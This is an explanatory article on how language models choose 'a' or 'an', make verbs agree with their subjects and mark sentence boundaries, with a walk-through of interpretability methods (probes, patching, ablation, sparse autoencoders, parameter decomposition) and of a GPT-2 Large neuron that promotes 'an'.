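# Components for articles, agreement and sentence boundaries in language models

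## Three grammatical choices and the parts of a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers over billions of words of text to improve its predictions. The trained model rarely makes a grammatical mistake, although nobody wrote the grammar of English into it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have looked for the parts of these models that are responsible for particular grammatical choices. Three such choices are whether to write "a" or "an", whether to use the singular or plural form of a verb, and whether to end the sentence. All three are easy to describe, so they are useful for studying the harder question of whether the network holds anything like a rule of grammar or only a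 large stock of separate cases.

Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, traces the idea of predicting text from its statistics to Claude Shannon, who in 1951 tested ways of predicting the next letter of an English text from the letters before it. Language models today usually use a decoder-only transformer, which predicts each word from the words before it, without access to the words after it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as the standard architecture of GPT, Gemini and Claude. The left-to-right order matters a good deal for grammar because the three choices depend on text in different places.

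### What each choice depends on

English uses "a" before a consonant sound and "an" before a vowel sound. A word's first letter usually indicates the right article, though not in "a university" or "an hour". Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, searched the vocabulary of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, and kept 8,934 word beginnings whose first letter indicates the right article and only 41 whose first letter indicates the wrong one. Word order is a much greater difficulty for a language model than these exceptions, because the model has to produce the article before the word that determines it. After "For lunch she ate", either article is grammatical, but "an" is a mistake if the next word is "sandwich".

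Verbs pose the opposite problem, because a present-tense verb agrees in number with the head noun of its subject, however far back that noun is, as in "The keys to the cabinet are missing". Here "cabinet" is an attractor, a noun between subject and verb whose number differs from the subject's. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018), which studies an older kind of network called an LSTM, gives an example in which seven tokens, including the plural nouns "estimates" and "economists", separate the singular subject "average" from its verb. According to the paper, any model doing this task has to recognise the number of the subject and of the verb, keep that information while it processes other words, and work out which noun belongs to which verb. A subject's number doesn't always come from a single word. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) uses the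 subject "Alice and Bob", which takes "walk" although each name on its own is singular.

Where a sentence can end depends on the whole clause. Before predicting a full stop, the model has to determine whether the clause is complete. "She opened the cabinet" can stop there and "The keys to the cabinet" cannot, although both end in the same two words. After a full stop, the model has to determine whether the sentence has ended, since full stops also appear in "Dr." and "3.5". The text after a sentence boundary starts with a capital letter and usually a new subject, so it is quite different from the text after an abbreviation.

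### Why a table of word pairs is not enough

One of the simplest predictors is a table that lists, for each word, how often each possible next word follows it. Its predictions, called bigram predictions, have the form $P(w_i \mid w_{i-1})$, the probability of a word given only the word before it.

Such a table fails on all three choices. In nearly every row, including the one for "ate", the entry for "a" will be larger than the entry for "an", because far more English words begin with a consonant than with a vowel, so the table would produce "a" almost every time. For the verb, the row for "cabinet" has fixed probabilities for "is" and "are", which cannot change when "key" becomes "keys" three words earlier. That row also gives a full stop the same probability whether or not the clause has a verb yet.

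Extending the table to cover more preceding words does not solve the problem. A vocabulary of 50,304 items allows about 2.5 billion pairs but about $3 \times 10^{23}$ sequences of five, nearly all of which no one has ever written. However many words the table covers, the subject can also be further back, which is why Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, conclude that simple models of this family cannot solve agreement. For the article, more preceding words help only to the extent that they make the coming noun easier to guess.

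Trained models contain something very like the table of pairs. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched GPT-2 and Pythia models (two families of openly available transformers) for a subset of weights that would reproduce bigram predictions with every other weight set to zero. Roughly 10 million weights were enough, regardless of model size. In Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights, a subset containing 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings produced surprisals (negative log probabilities) that correlated at 0.959 with the table's. The correlation for the full model was only 0.632. The rest of the network therefore moves predictions away from word-pair statistics, and the components that produce "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" must contribute to that shift.

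Researchers test agreement with minimal pairs, which are two inputs that differ only in the property under study, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) describes an older variant that keeps the subject fixed and compares the probabilities of two continuations, as in "the boy eats" and "the boy eat". Varying the subject reveals when a model ignores it, as the training records of Yao and colleagues show. After 512 of 143,000 training steps, their Pythia models preferred the singular verb whatever the subject was. Scored one sentence at a time, these models would get about 50%. Yao and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the model gets both members right, and by that measure no model reached 2%. By step 2,000, the median over ten training runs of the 410-million-weight model was 96.9%.

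### One sentence through a transformer

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are whole words if the words are common and fragments if they are not. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, follow the words "The man I saw yesterday" through Pythia-70M, a very small model with six layers. The text becomes five tokens, numbers 510, 637, 309, 3047 and 11066 in the vocabulary. Tokens do not reliably correspond to grammatical units. "Go" is number 564 and "goes" is number 4566, with nothing in the numbers to connect them, and "upholds" is split into "up" and "holds". A model therefore cannot make a verb singular by adding an "s". It has to learn, for each of hundreds of common verbs, which two tokens are forms of the same word. Tokens also don't show how words sound, which makes the article an interesting case because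 the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the sound that follows.

The first operation replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers (512 of them in Pythia-70M) that the model has learned for that token. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the arithmetic. Writing $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$, one layer does this:

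$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \sum_h \text{head}_h(x_1, \dots, x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one, and they are the only part of the network that moves information between positions. A head computes a query vector at the current position $i$ and a key vector at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, then turns the match between the query and each key into weights $a_{ij}$ that add up to one. Its output is $\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$, where the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine which information the head reads from position $j$ and in what form it writes that information at position $i$.

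The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time and consists of many neurons. A neuron has a vector of input weights $w_{\text{in}}$ and a vector of output weights $w_{\text{out}}$. Its activation is $n = g(x^{\text{mid}} \cdot w_{\text{in}})$, where $g$ is a function that lets large positive values through and flattens most negative ones to nearly zero, and the neuron then adds $n\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream. The input weights thus fix which patterns make the neuron active, and the output weights fix what it contributes when it is. (In Pythia models the heads and the MLP of a layer both read the same $x_i$. In many other models the MLP comes after the heads, as in the formula.)

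After the last layer comes the unembedding, a matrix with one vector $u_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary. The dot product of the final residual stream with $u_t$ is the token's logit $z_t$, a raw score, and the softmax function turns all the logits into probabilities:

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}, \qquad \log \frac{P(\text{is})}{P(\text{are})} = z_{\text{is}} - z_{\text{are}}$$

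The second equation follows because the sum over the vocabulary cancels, and it makes grammatical choices much easier to study. The relative probability of two verb forms depends only on the difference between their logits. In Pythia-1B, according to Yao and colleagues, that difference averages 3.48 in favour of the correct verb on sentences of the "keys to the cabinet" kind, so the correct form is typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. The final residual stream is a sum of everything the heads and neurons have added, so each component's direct contribution to the logit difference is, apart from a last rescaling step, the dot product of its output with $u_{\text{is}} - u_{\text{are}}$.

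Before running their experiments, Solinsky and Pakhomov hypothesized how a model gets from "The man I saw yesterday" to "is". The residual stream at "man" holds a mark for a singular noun, probably from the embedding onwards. At "yesterday", where the model has to predict the verb, an attention head in some later layer forms a query that matches the key at "man", because that key marks the subject of a coming verb. The head then copies the singular mark to "yesterday", and its output matrix converts "singular noun" into something closer to "singular verb next". The unembedding vectors of "is", "says" and "does" all point partly in that direction, so their logits rise together. The experiments led them to change one detail, since the model seems to mark plural subjects and leave the singular as the default.

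### Detecting, carrying and promoting

A component on that route can detect a property of the input, carry information from one position to another, or promote an output token by raising its logit. Yao and colleagues found a separate set of components for each job in Pythia-1B. Ten neurons at the subject are strongly active on plural nouns, and one attention head in a late layer carries the noun's grammatical number forward. At the position where the verb is due, eight more neurons affect which form the model chooses, some favouring the correct one and some working against it.

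The distinction matters because evidence for one job is often mistaken for evidence of another. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists, among its neurons for agreement, one that responds to plural subjects in English and another that becomes active just before forms of "be" in any language. The second neuron's activity alone does not establish that it helps produce the verb, since a neuron can be active before a word without raising the word's logit. Only its output weights or an experiment can show whether it does.

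The mistake also occurs in the other direction. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature (a direction in the model's activations that is active on few inputs) that strongly promoted plural verbs whenever they switched it on at the end of phrases like "The dogs that the woman sees". When they left the model alone, however, the feature's strength depended on whether the nearer noun, "woman", was singular or plural, and not on the number of "dogs". The feature could promote the right verb, but Pythia-70M did not use it that way in those sentences.

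Agreement needs all three jobs, and the other two choices divide them differently. To choose between "a" and "an", the model must detect the first sound of a word that is not yet in the input. Kim and Lee find a prediction of that word at the position where the article is due, so no head has to fetch the noun, though heads do have to gather the context needed to predict it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports features that represent the planned word. These features raise the right article partly by themselves and partly by activating other features that promote "a" or "an". For sentence boundaries, a component that is active just after a sentence has ended is a detector, and a component that raises the logit of the full stop is a promoter. The two may be separate and unconnected.

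### Size and scope

Granularity, or how finely a model divides up its grammar, has two senses that are easy to confuse. It can refer to a mechanism's size, which is the number of units it takes up, or to its scope, which is the range of words, constructions and languages it is used for.

The size of a mechanism means little unless we know what kind of component is being counted. Yao and colleagues' agreement mechanism in Pythia-1B consists of 18 of the model's 131,072 neurons and one of its 128 heads. That is a very small share, and they describe it as one route for number information, not the complete mechanism, because another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry part of the signal. But counting a head as one unit is a convention. A single head in Pythia-1B has about as many weights as 512 neurons, so most of the mechanism's weights are in its one head.

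To learn how widely the mechanism applies, researchers test it on sentences other than those that led to its discovery. Yao and colleagues found their mechanism using subjects followed by a prepositional phrase. It worked about as well on sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb and on sentences from Wikipedia, and somewhat less well when the verb directly followed the subject. It failed on sentence templates with an added adverb.

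Neither measure can replace the other. A model that always picks the right article might have thousands of separate preferences, one for each noun, which would make the mechanism large and each of its parts specific to a single word. Or it might have one component that responds to vowel sounds in general. The two models would produce identical outputs on familiar nouns, so a benchmark of those nouns could not distinguish them. Their outputs would differ on a word absent from their training data, because only the general component would give an answer.

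## How a component is found and its role tested

To find the parts of a model that produce a grammatical choice, researchers first read the activations inside it to see what information is present. To establish that the model uses that information, they have to change activations and measure the effect on the output.

### Reading activations with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the text from a model's activations, while the model itself stays as it is. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the form of the most common kind, the linear probe:

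$$\hat{y} = g(W_{\text{probe}}\,h_\ell + b_{\text{probe}})$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$, training sets $W_{\text{probe}}$ and $b_{\text{probe}}$, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. For grammatical number, $W_{\text{probe}}$ is a single direction. The probe takes the dot product of the activations and this direction, then predicts "plural" or "singular" depending on which side of a threshold the result falls.

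Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, trained such probes on BERT, an older transformer that fills in a missing word from the text on both sides of it. In every layer, the activations at nouns and verbs removed nearly all uncertainty about whether the word was singular or plural. But a probe can do well just by memorising which words are plural, because "key" and "keys" are different tokens. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a control task in which researchers give each word a random label and train a second probe to predict it. If the second probe does about as well as the first, the first one's accuracy may come only from memorising words.

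Even when a probe passes this test, the model may not use the information. Lasri and colleagues call an encoding functional if the model relies on it and spurious if only the probe does. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably read many future tokens from this model's activations, even though the task needs no planning. Similarly, finding "accountant" in the activations before an article does not show that it caused the model to output "an".

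A weak probe result doesn't rule out a causal role either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the positions showing an object influenced the model's answer, even though probes could barely recover the count from them. In the last layer, probes could recover the count from those positions, but changing them had no effect on the answer.

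In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the information a probe detects with the information a model uses. The probe detected whether a statement was true, while the model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, labelled statements true or false under an instruction to answer deceptively. They split the activations into features and ranked them by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, then by how sensitive the model's answer was to the feature. The top 16 features in each ranking had only two in common. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both measures changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked high only on similarity to the probe and 1% for 16 random features. The study tested one probe in one model and did not involve grammar, but the probe was a good one, and most of the features it weighted heavily had little effect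 on the model's behaviour.

One way to turn a probe into a test of use is to delete what it reads. If $\theta$ is the probe's direction, multiplying the activations by

$$P = I - \frac{\theta\theta^\top}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}$$

removes everything along $\theta$ and leaves the rest alone. Lasri and colleagues repeated this, training a new probe after each deletion, until no linear probe could recover number. They then checked whether BERT could still choose the right verb form. From these experiments they concluded that BERT does rely on a linear encoding of number, and that it uses separate directions for nouns and for verbs. The conclusion rests on the deletion, with the probe serving only to pick the target.

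### Patching and ablation

Activation patching replaces a component's activation in one run of the model with its activation from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. To test an attention head's role in agreement, a researcher runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The key to the cabinet" with that head's activation replaced by the saved one. The researcher measures how far this moves the model's preference from "is" towards "are", then repeats the patch and measurement for every other component of interest.

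The choice of sentence pair determines which components the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from an Italian translation locates the components that represent the language, whereas patching from "The Louvre is in" locates those that deal with the landmark. A pair that uses "key" in one sentence and "keys" in the other differs only in number. A component that raises the logits of all verbs equally has the same activation in both runs, so patching it does nothing. This is useful if the question is about number, but the experiment will also miss components that are essential to producing any verb.

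Researchers usually report the result as the share of the logit difference that a patch recovers. Writing $LD$ for the logit difference,

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The corrupted run receives the patch, which should restore the behaviour of the clean run. A recovery of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that patching this one component restored the whole preference. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference partly because it can reveal components that work against the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer it to probabilities, because adding 2 to a logit may raise a token's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting point. However, a patch that simply damages the model tends to bring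 the two logits closer together, which looks like partial recovery, so each logit is worth checking separately.

In ablation, which needs no second sentence, the researcher sets a component's activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and measures what the model can no longer do. The average is usually better because zero has no special meaning for most components and may be a value they never take. But ablation removes everything the component contributes, not just information about grammatical number, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise patching in most situations.

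Yao and colleagues use both methods and define a score for each. Let $b$ be the base sentence ("The key to the cabinet"), $s$ the source sentence ("The keys to the cabinet"), and $\ell_b$ and $\ell_s$ the verbs that fit them. Their agreement gap $G$ is the logit difference between $\ell_b$ and $\ell_s$, averaged over many such pairs. It should be positive when the model reads the base sentence ($G^{b}$) and negative when it reads the source sentence ($G^{s}$). For a component or set of components $C$,

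$$\text{Nec}(C) = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C \leftarrow \text{avg}}}{G^{b}}, \qquad \text{Suff}(C) = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C \leftarrow s}}{G^{b} - G^{s}}$$

In the first formula, $G^{C\leftarrow\text{avg}}$ is the gap on the base sentence with $C$ set to its average. In the second, $G^{C\leftarrow s}$ is the gap on the base sentence with $C$ set to its value from the source sentence. Sufficiency is the recovery formula with the source sentence as the clean run and the base sentence as the corrupted one.

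As an invented example, suppose the gap is +4 on the singular sentence and −4 on the plural one. Head A contributes +3 and −3 of this, and other components contribute the remaining +1 and −1. The head's average contribution is 0, so ablating it on the singular sentence lowers the gap from 4 to 1, and its necessity is (4 − 1)/4 = 75%. Swapping in its value from the plural sentence changes its contribution from +3 to −3. The gap becomes −2, so the model now gives "are" the higher score, and sufficiency is (4 − (−2))/(4 − (−4)) = 75%.

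### Why the two scores can disagree

The scores agreed in that example because the contributions added up and no other component reacted to the change. In trained models, other components often do react. Some models have backup heads, which contribute little until another head stops working and then take over part of its job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backups compensated for about 70% of what was lost.

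Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model also has a backup, head B, which becomes active only when A's signal is missing and then restores 70% of what A contributed. Ablating A removes 3 points from the gap, B restores 2.1, and the gap ends up at 3.1. When A carries the plural signal instead, B stays inactive because A's signal isn't missing.

| Invented example | Head A alone | Head A with backup head B |
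|---|---|---|
| Gap on the singular sentence | +4 | +4 |
| Gap on the plural sentence | −4 | −4 |
| Singular sentence, A ablated | +1 | +3.1 |
| Singular sentence, A's value swapped | −2 | −2 |
| Necessity of A | 75% | 22.5% |
| Sufficiency of A | 75% | 75% |

Head A does the same thing in both columns, yet a researcher who ablated only A would conclude in the second case that it hardly matters. Ablating A and B together would reduce the gap to 1 and bring necessity back up to 75%, but the researcher would first need to know that B exists.

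Conversely, a component can be necessary for a behaviour but unable to produce it alone. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron detects the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". Disrupting either component breaks the completion. If researchers instead start from two random words and restore the components one at a time, restoring the head's output does not bring back "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron's output does, because that output already contains the result of the earlier steps. A late component can therefore score high on sufficiency even though earlier ones did most of the computation.

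Researchers use path patching to separate routes through the model. The changed activation reaches only one chosen later component, and the rest of the model receives the original. Yao and colleagues use a related method to match neurons with heads. They patch a neuron at the subject and measure the effect, then patch it again while holding fixed what a particular head reads from that position. The part of the effect that disappears must have travelled through that head.

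Some components make the right answer less likely, so a circuit that includes all the helpful components and leaves out the harmful ones can perform better than the full model. A list of components may therefore still be incomplete even if the circuit scores near or above 100% of the full model's performance. Heimersheim and Nanda regard this as an unsolved problem.

### Gradients as a shortlist

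Yao and colleagues report that measuring the necessity or sufficiency of one set of components takes one to two seconds on their hardware. At that rate, patching every neuron in Pythia-1B separately would take 36 to 73 hours for one score at one token position.

Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate from calculus. The gradient of an output measure $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to an activation $n$ gives the effect of a very small change in $n$, so multiplying it by the size of the actual change gives an approximate effect of the patch:

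$$\hat{c}(n) = (n_{\text{patch}} - n_{\text{original}})^\top\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every component at once. The estimate can be inaccurate because a patch is not a small change. A neuron's activation function may be nearly flat at its current input but steep a little further on, and these errors accumulate over many layers.

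Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula but replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. Relevance patching (RelP) treats some quantities as constants during the backward pass, including the attention weights and the scaling factor in each normalisation step. For an activation function of the form $x\,\Phi(x)$, it uses $\Phi(x)$, the slope of the straight line from the origin to the neuron's current point on the curve, instead of the slope of the curve at that point.

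RelP can be much more accurate than attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with real patching on sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. However, they added up the scores over the whole output vector, so the 0.956 doesn't measure how well RelP ranks individual neurons. They also used RelP to find features for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, where it did about as well as integrated gradients, a slower method that averages gradients over many intermediate inputs.

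Yao and colleagues use a version of RelP that needs no second sentence and scores each neuron by its activation times the modified gradient. One pass over 400 examples covers all the neurons at a position in about 40 seconds. They describe RelP as a "hypothesis generator" for choosing neurons to test, and rely on necessity and sufficiency to decide which ones matter, which seems right. A low score is only weak evidence that a neuron is irrelevant, because RelP approximates patching one component at a time and, like patching, can miss redundant components.

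### Features and directions

Neurons and heads are part of the architecture, and each one doesn't necessarily have a single function. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Other methods therefore learn new units from the model's activations, and researchers can patch and ablate these units in the same way.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation vector $h$ from a longer vector $z$ in which nearly all entries are zero:

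$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry $z_i$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. Because few features may be active at once, training favours features that stand for something recurrent in the text. To ablate a set $S$ of them, one subtracts what they contribute:

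$$\tilde{h} = h - \sum_{i \in S} z_i\, d_i$$

The reconstruction is never perfect. Tiwari and colleagues used an autoencoder with 16,384 features, and its rebuilt vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the originals. No feature captures the missing part, so an analysis that uses only features leaves it out.

Transcoders have the same equations but a different target. A transcoder receives the input of an MLP block and learns to predict the block's output, so it stands in for the computation rather than only describing the activations at one point. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses transcoders to calculate exactly how much each feature directly raises or lowers each later feature and each logit, and draws the result as a graph. The calculation holds the attention weights and normalisation factors at their original values, so it leaves out any influence a feature has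 on where the heads attend.

To label a feature, researchers look at the inputs on which it is most active, which suggest what it detects. They also look at the tokens whose unembedding vectors have the largest dot products with the feature's direction, which suggest what it promotes.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from the behaviour instead. Autoencoders and transcoders learn features without being told what to look for, whereas DAS looks for the part of the activation space that controls one specified choice. In the simplest case this part is a single direction $v$ of length one. The method replaces only the base activation's component along $v$ with the source's:

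$$h_b' = h_b + v\,v^\top (h_s - h_b)$$

Training adjusts $v$ until the swap makes the model produce the source sentence's verb as often as possible. Yao and colleagues used this method to trace the number signal in Pythia-1B's main agreement head to one dimension out of 256.

DAS searches for a direction that has the desired effect, so finding one is not surprising, and the model may not normally use it. Similarly, Solinsky and Pakhomov's feature in Pythia-70M could promote the right verb, although the model did not use it that way. To check for this, Yao and colleagues also changed the other 255 dimensions and left $v$ alone. This had little effect on agreement, which is good evidence that $v$ carries most of what the head contributes.

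### Decomposing the weights

All these learned units describe activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object that a transcoder has a different mathematical form from the network it imitates, so it is hard to relate its features to the weights that do the computing or to predict how they will behave on a different kind of text. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), divides the weights themselves. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder $\Delta^l$:

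$$W^l = \sum_c \vec{U}^l_c\,(\vec{V}^l_c)^\top + \Delta^l$$

The vector $\vec{V}_c$ determines which pattern a subcomponent reads from the incoming activations, and $\vec{U}_c$ determines what it writes when that pattern is present. A neuron's output weights form a rank-one piece of the MLP's output matrix. VPD can use other rank-one pieces, including ones that span several attention heads, and more of them than the matrix has rows or columns.

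Many such sums are possible, so Bushnaq and colleagues train the decomposition towards four aims. The pieces should add up to the original weights (parameter faithfulness). As few pieces as possible should matter on any one input (minimality). Removing any combination of the unimportant pieces should leave the output unchanged (mechanistic faithfulness). Each piece should contain as little computational machinery as possible (simplicity).

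The third aim requires deciding which subcomponents are unimportant. A second network, trained together with the subcomponents, gives each one a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every token. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask $m_c$, which can take any value from $g_c$ to 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 is therefore left intact, while one with importance 0 can be shrunk by any amount or removed. The model's output probabilities should hardly change, whichever masks the method chooses.

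There are too many combinations of masks to try them all. The method's predecessor, which *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) tested on small artificial networks, draws masks at random. VPD also searches for adversarial masks, the ones that change the output most, and trains the decomposition to withstand them. The full training objective combines five penalties, which apply to output changes under random masks, output changes under adversarial masks, high importance values, subcomponents that are important too often, and a large remainder.

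VPD's requirement covers every combination of removals because subcomponents can cancel each other out. Suppose one subcomponent raises the logit of "are" by 2 and another lowers it by 2. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that only removes all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents together would miss them. Removing just one changes the output, so VPD has to count both as important. This matters for agreement because Yao and colleagues found neurons that push for the correct verb and others that push against it.

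VPD meets its third aim only in part. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million weights and measured the KL divergence between its original and masked outputs, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 when the search for damaging masks ran for 20 steps, but 25.3 after 160 steps and 40.2 after 320. They argue that complete robustness would not be desirable. Still, a claim that a subcomponent is unimportant for a sentence holds only against a fairly weak search for damaging masks, and it depends on importance values that a network estimates.

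### Checks on a claim

Changing almost any part of a network has some effect, so when changing a set of components changes the verb, the first comparison to make is with random components of the same kind and number. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* compared features for a planned noun with random features active at the same position. Setting the random features to zero also sometimes harmed the choice of article. Multiplying activations by five separated the two groups much more clearly, because it improved the model's choice of "an" when applied to the planning features but not when applied to the random ones.

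Components also need testing on examples that weren't used to select them. Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half of their statements and ablated them on the other half. Ablating the features that ranked highly for both the probe and the model changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for the probe's own features and 1.0% for random features. The shared features clearly had a larger effect than random ones, but their advantage over the probe's features was smaller than in the main result.

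New examples of the same sentence pattern are an easy test. For a harder one, Yao and colleagues varied the pattern by putting an adjective before a noun, adding an opening phrase such as "At the office", or lengthening the distractor. They also replaced the vocabulary with 13 subject nouns and 36 verb pairs that had not appeared in the search. These changes can reveal that a component that appeared to depend on grammatical number actually depends on a position in the sentence or on a few words.

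Natural text contains combinations that no template does, but it has no ready-made minimal pairs. For their Wikipedia test, Yao and colleagues took 80 sentence openings, half with singular subjects and half with plural ones, and wrote a partner for each by hand. For example, they paired "The origins of Imagism are" with "The origin of Imagism is". They also had to change past-tense verbs to the present so that the verbs would show whether the subject was singular or plural. The sample is small, but the openings vary more in length and topic than template phrases such as "The guard near the doctors".

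The last check is whether ablating a component also disrupts other behavior, since a component can score high on necessity simply because the model stops working without it. Yao and colleagues left the first layer's MLP at the subject out of their circuit because ablating it did such broad damage that they could not isolate its effect on agreement. Tiwari and colleagues guarded against this problem by confirming that the model still answered "True" or "False" after every ablation, and by measuring how much its output probabilities changed overall.

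Side effects may also occur outside the test sentences. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations, one when the incoming activations matched $\vec{V}_c$ strongly and the other when they pointed the opposite way. Researchers who test only agreement sentences could easily find one of those computations and miss the other.

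## A neuron in GPT-2 Large that promotes "an"

In *We Discovered An Neuron*, a 2023 entry to a 48-hour hackathon, Joseph Miller and Clement Neo used activation patching to find a single neuron that makes GPT-2 Large more likely to write "an". They wanted to know how the model can choose the right article before it has written the noun. The neuron explains only part of this, because it acts near the end of the computation, when the model already has most of the information it needs.

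### From one prompt to one neuron

Miller and Neo first needed a prompt that would make "an" the top prediction, which was hard because "a" is much more common. They found none for GPT-2 Small and moved to GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters and 36 layers, numbered from 0 to 35. Given the prompt "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear ...", the model gave " an" a probability of 64%. (The token includes the space, so it differs from the "an" inside a longer word.) Without the first sentence, continuations such as "picked up" were more likely than an article.

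The second prompt in the pair replaces "apple" with "lemon", which changes the top prediction to " a". An article should come next in both prompts, so patching between them isolates the choice between " a" and " an".

Before patching anything, Miller and Neo applied the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream after each layer by the unembedding matrix as if that layer were the last. On the apple prompt, " a" scored higher than " an" through most of the network, and the difference moved sharply towards " an" after the MLP of layer 31. They think the earlier layers mostly establish that an indefinite article comes next, in which case " a" is the better guess.

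They then ran the lemon prompt and replaced one layer's activation at a time with its activation from the apple prompt. The MLPs in layers 0 and 31 stood out. The layer 0 MLP matters for almost everything GPT-2 does, so we can learn little about articles from its effect. Patching the layer 31 MLP recovered 49% of the logit difference. The attention results suggested that information about "apple" reaches the position of "picked" in layer 26.

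The neurons of one MLP layer do not feed into each other, so Miller and Neo could patch each neuron of layer 31 separately. Neuron 892 recovered 50% of the difference by itself, slightly more than the whole layer. The several thousand other neurons in the layer therefore had almost no combined effect, though some may have pushed in opposite directions and cancelled out. The remaining half of the difference must come from elsewhere in the model. This is consistent with the logit lens, which made layer 31 look decisive, because the lens shows only how the prediction develops within one run. Miller and Neo suggest that a later layer promotes " a" in the lemon run and that the patch hardly changes this.

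One of the hackathon judges, who signed as Neel, wrote that he had not seen anyone seriously apply activation patching to neurons before. He found the patching results convincing and the rest of the evidence weaker. A year later, *AtP* (2024) treated every neuron at every token position as a separate candidate in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Miller and Neo had patched individual neurons only in layer 31, so they could have missed an important neuron in another layer if other neurons in that layer cancelled its effect.

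### How the neuron raises the logit

Neuron 892 favours " an" over " a" by directly raising the logit of " an". The dot product of its output weights with the vector for " an" is much larger than with the vectors for random tokens such as " any" and " had". Miller and Neo call this dot product the neuron's congruence with a token. No other neuron in the model has nearly as high a congruence with " an". A neuron could also favour " an" less directly, by lowering the logit of " a" or by writing a signal that a neuron in a later layer converts into support for " an".

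Congruence times the neuron's activation $n$ is what the neuron adds directly to the token's logit, leaving the final rescaling aside. The neuron therefore multiplies the odds of " an" over " a" by

$$e^{\,n\,(w_{\text{out}} \cdot u_{\text{an}} \,-\, w_{\text{out}} \cdot u_{\text{a}})}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that without the neuron the logit of " an" is 1 below that of " a". The odds of " an" against " a" are then $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, so " an" has 27% of the probability that the two articles share. If the neuron has an activation of 4 and a congruence of 0.6 with " an" and 0.1 with " a", it adds 2.4 to the logit of " an" and 0.4 to that of " a". This moves the difference from −1 to +1. The odds rise by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$ to about 2.7, and " an" now has 73% of the shared probability.

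The same activation would not be enough if " an" had started 5 below " a". It would still multiply the odds by 7.4, but only from 0.007 to 0.05, leaving " a" 20 times as probable. Whether the neuron changes the model's choice therefore depends on what the other components have contributed.

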